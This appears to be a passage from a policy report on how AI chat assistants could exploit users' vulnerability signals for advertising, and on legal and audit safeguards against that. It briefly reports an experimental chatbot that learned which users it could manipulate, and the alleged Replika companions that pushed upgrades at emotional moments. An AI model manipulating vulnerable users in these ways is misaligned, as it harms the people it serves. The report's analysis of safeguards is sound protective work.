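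Replika, a companion app, earns money from subscriptions and has told users that it does not share their conversations with advertisers. In January 2025 several campaign groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, alleging that Replika's companions urged people to upgrade at especially emotional or sexual moments in a conversation. They also alleged that the app sent blurred "romantic" pictures and offered a paid plan to users who tapped on them. These are allegations, but they illustrate how a company could profit from an emotional signal without involving advertisers.

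### Purpose limitation

European law requires a company to decide whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose. The company has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the person. Using a suicide risk label to sell something would almost certainly fail this test.

Regulators have punished comparable misuse. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million after American authorities accused it of asking users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then letting advertisers use them to target ads. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million over charges that it had shared health information with Facebook and other companies for advertising after promising to keep it private. Both cases rested on American law against deceiving consumers, so a company that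 had disclosed the advertising use from the start would have been harder to accuse.

Purpose limitation has the same weakness. OpenAI's European policy lists personalised ads, age estimation and preventing harm as separate purposes, but all three may draw on what users type. The rule can therefore stop the ad system from using a label that OpenAI created to prevent harm, but the system may be able to infer the same thing from the same conversation. The experimental chatbot learned from ratings which users it could manipulate. An ad system that learns in a similar way from clicks alone may never produce anything that an investigator would recognise as a label.

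Companies can also get around these limits by obtaining the user's consent. European law requires explicit consent for most commercial uses of health data, and the European Court of Justice held in 2022 that this protection extends to data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. Data about financial difficulty don't have the same protection. If the English courts keep their objective test of consent, a user's click will count as consent even if she was in no state to make a sensible choice.

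Enforcement can be slow. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million for violations dating from early 2023. The developer had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and had failed to check their ages.

### Utah's limits on ads in mental health chatbots

A 2025 Utah law addresses the problem more directly. It bars companies that supply mental health chatbots from using what a person types to decide whether to show an ad, what to advertise or how to present it. Companies must also clearly label any ad in a conversation, and may not sell the user's input or, with some exceptions, share it. The state can fine them up to $2,500 per violation.

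If this law covered ChatGPT, OpenAI could not use a user's conversation about rent to choose an ad she sees days later. The rule would be much easier to enforce than a ban on exploitation because an investigator would not have to prove that the user was vulnerable, that OpenAI knew it, or that the ad harmed her. It would also apply whether or not OpenAI had labeled her as vulnerable.

But the law covers only chatbots that their suppliers present as offering therapy or mental health support, or that a reasonable person would believe can provide it. A general assistant probably falls outside the law, even though far more people in distress may use one. The company can also use a person's messages to advertise the chatbot itself. This exception could therefore cover an app that offers users a subscription when they are loneliest, which is the use most tempting to a company that depends on subscriptions.

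### The European ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The European Union's AI Act has a broader rule, which took effect in February 2025. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

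The ban applies if distorting behaviour is the objective *or the effect* of the system. A company cannot avoid it merely by showing that nobody intended the result, so the ban can cover a system that has learned from clicks or ratings to exploit people. The European Commission's guidelines on the Act give the example of an algorithm that targets people in severe financial difficulty with ads for predatory financial products.

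But a company could use any of these conditions as a defence. Grief and loneliness do not clearly count as a disability or a social or economic situation. The company could argue that an ad informed a user without distorting her behaviour, or that a loan at 25% interest did her no significant harm. The Act's preamble also says that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The ban therefore works best against extreme cases, while most of the revenue uses in the table would lead to a long argument about harm. Proving what influenced a particular ad would require records that only the company has.

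### Who controls the threshold

A company can put its safety staff in charge of the threshold and forbid the advertising team from changing it. American regulators set a precedent in 2011 when they told banks to have their models challenged by people with enough independence and authority to force changes, because the staff who build or use a model may benefit from overlooking its faults.

This works only if the safety staff are not held responsible for lost revenue. Removing all ads for everyone flagged by the classifier in the earlier example would affect 1.1% of users. If those users saw a typical number of ads, the company would lose about 1.1% of its ad revenue. That is more than seven times the share of revenue that Meta let its enforcement team give up. A safety team with a similar limit would have to raise the threshold for flagging users, whoever officially controlled it.

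The advertising team might also avoid the threshold by training its own model on the same conversations. The restriction would therefore have to cover any model that predicts the same thing, not just the official classifier.

OpenAI publishes a log of changes to its ad policies, so outsiders can see that it relaxed the rule on medical advice in April. But the log covers only the wording of the policies, not the classifiers' thresholds, and ContentGrip's *ChatGPT ads add exclusions, but targeting controls still lag* reports that even advertisers cannot see how OpenAI classifies conversations. OpenAI could also log each threshold change and the number of conversations affected. Publishing exact thresholds might help people evade a classifier that looks for abuse, but hardly anyone would gain from tricking one that detects grief.

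### Records of every use

An automatic log could record each time a system reads a vulnerability label, along with the score, the threshold, the name of the system and what it did next. If the subscription team's software read the label for emotional dependence, the log would show it. The company could not then claim that marketing staff had no access to the information, and an investigator would not have to rely on employees' memories. Such logs would also have let the ICO check Sky Betting and Gaming's account of which customers it left out of its marketing.

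ChatGPT users can already see a small part of such a record. OpenAI lets them view the ads they have seen and the topics it used to make ads more relevant, and ask why a particular ad appeared. A user could notice that "debt" was one of her topics, but she would not learn which safety labels OpenAI had attached to her conversations or whether other parts of the company had used them.

Records can capture only what the company has labelled, so they would miss an ad system that responds to distress without labelling it as distress. They would also be sensitive. A breach of a database of everyone who had seemed suicidal could seriously harm the people in it, and insurers or employers might want the data. The company could reduce this risk by replacing names with codes and deleting old entries, but deleting them too soon would leave investigators with nothing to examine.

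### Comparing flagged and unflagged users

An outside auditor could check what happens to people, but comparing the ads that flagged and unflagged users see would not be enough, because the two groups also talk about different things. Someone in debt will ask about loans more often, and may see more loan ads for that reason alone.

A better method is to compare people just above the threshold with people just below it. If the threshold is 0.70, users who score 0.69 and 0.71 are probably very similar, but the company treats only the second group as vulnerable. Let Y be the number of loan ads a person sees in the following week. The effect of the label is then roughly

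average Y just above the threshold − average Y just below it.

If the company uses the label to protect people, the result should be zero or negative. If the result is positive, the company is probably using the label to sell loans. This method would miss a system that uses the score itself rather than the threshold, because such a system would treat scores of 0.69 and 0.71 almost the same.

An auditor with access to the ad system could deal with that problem by running the system twice on the same conversations, once with a person's sensitive past chats and once without them. If the woman in the earlier example gets a loan ad only when the input includes what she wrote on Monday, the system has used her hardship to select the ad. This test would work even if the company had never labelled her as vulnerable.

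Researchers without such access could open pairs of test accounts. One account in each pair would mention unpaid rent on Monday, and both would ask the same question about loans on Thursday. If loan ads normally appeared in 5% of these conversations but in 10% after a mention of unpaid rent, the researchers would need about 430 accounts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible, but OpenAI uses an account's age to help predict the user's age, so it might mistake some new test accounts for children's and show them no ads.

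Similar tests have worked on Facebook. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job ads and asked Facebook to show them to the same broad audience. Facebook's system showed the ads for supermarket cashiers to an audience that was 85% women. The researchers had not requested this skew, so it must have come from how the system chose who saw the ads.

In 2022 Meta settled a housing discrimination case with the US Department of Justice. It agreed to reduce differences, for most housing ads, between the people who saw an ad and everyone eligible to see it, and an outside reviewer checked the results. By the end of 2023, the two groups had to be within 10% of each other in their balance of men and women for 91.7% of these ads, and in estimated race for 81%. A regulator could set similar limits on how many more loan ads a chat assistant shows to people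 in financial hardship than to other users. But Meta accepted its limits only as part of a legal settlement, and a company that pays for a voluntary audit can usually choose what the auditor examines.

### What strict separation would block

An ad system can withhold ads from a user because she is grieving or is 15 only if it receives that information. The simplest safeguard, which is to keep vulnerability signals away from every commercial system, would therefore block this protection too. Utah's law has the same problem if read literally. It bars a mental health chatbot from using a person's messages to decide *whether* to show an ad, which would include deciding to withhold one because she is in distress. The only sure way to comply would be to carry no ads for other products, or to show them without regard to anything users type.

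Using past conversations to choose ads can also protect people. Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT about a miscarriage in March and asks for help planning a family party in April. If ChatGPT ignored the earlier conversation when choosing ads, it might show her baby clothes. Audits also need sensitive data. Meta, for example, had to estimate people's race to reduce racial differences in who saw housing ads.

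Separation can also keep useful offers from people who need them. OpenAI does not accept ads from government bodies, including public service announcements, so a health department cannot use ChatGPT ads to tell people about a free clinic. A company could partly make up for this by letting the assistant recommend free help when it detects a problem, as long as nobody pays for the recommendation. Utah similarly allows chatbots to recommend a licensed professional.

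A one-way rule would preserve most of these benefits. The company could use a vulnerability signal to remove an ad, but not to add one, move one up the ranking, raise a bid or time an offer. If A is the set of ads a person could see without the signal, and B the set she could see with it, the rule requires

B ⊆ A,

which means that the signal can never make a new ad available to her. The remaining ads would also have to stay in the order they would have had without it.

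A company could still abuse this rule, because removing some things steers people toward what is left. If ads for a bank account, a budgeting app and a loan are available and the signal removes the first two, the user sees the loan ad. The company could prevent this by leaving the space empty whenever the signal removes an ad. But it would then lose the ad's whole price, instead of the difference between that price and the next ad's, so it would have a stronger reason to set the threshold so high that the signal rarely removed an ad.
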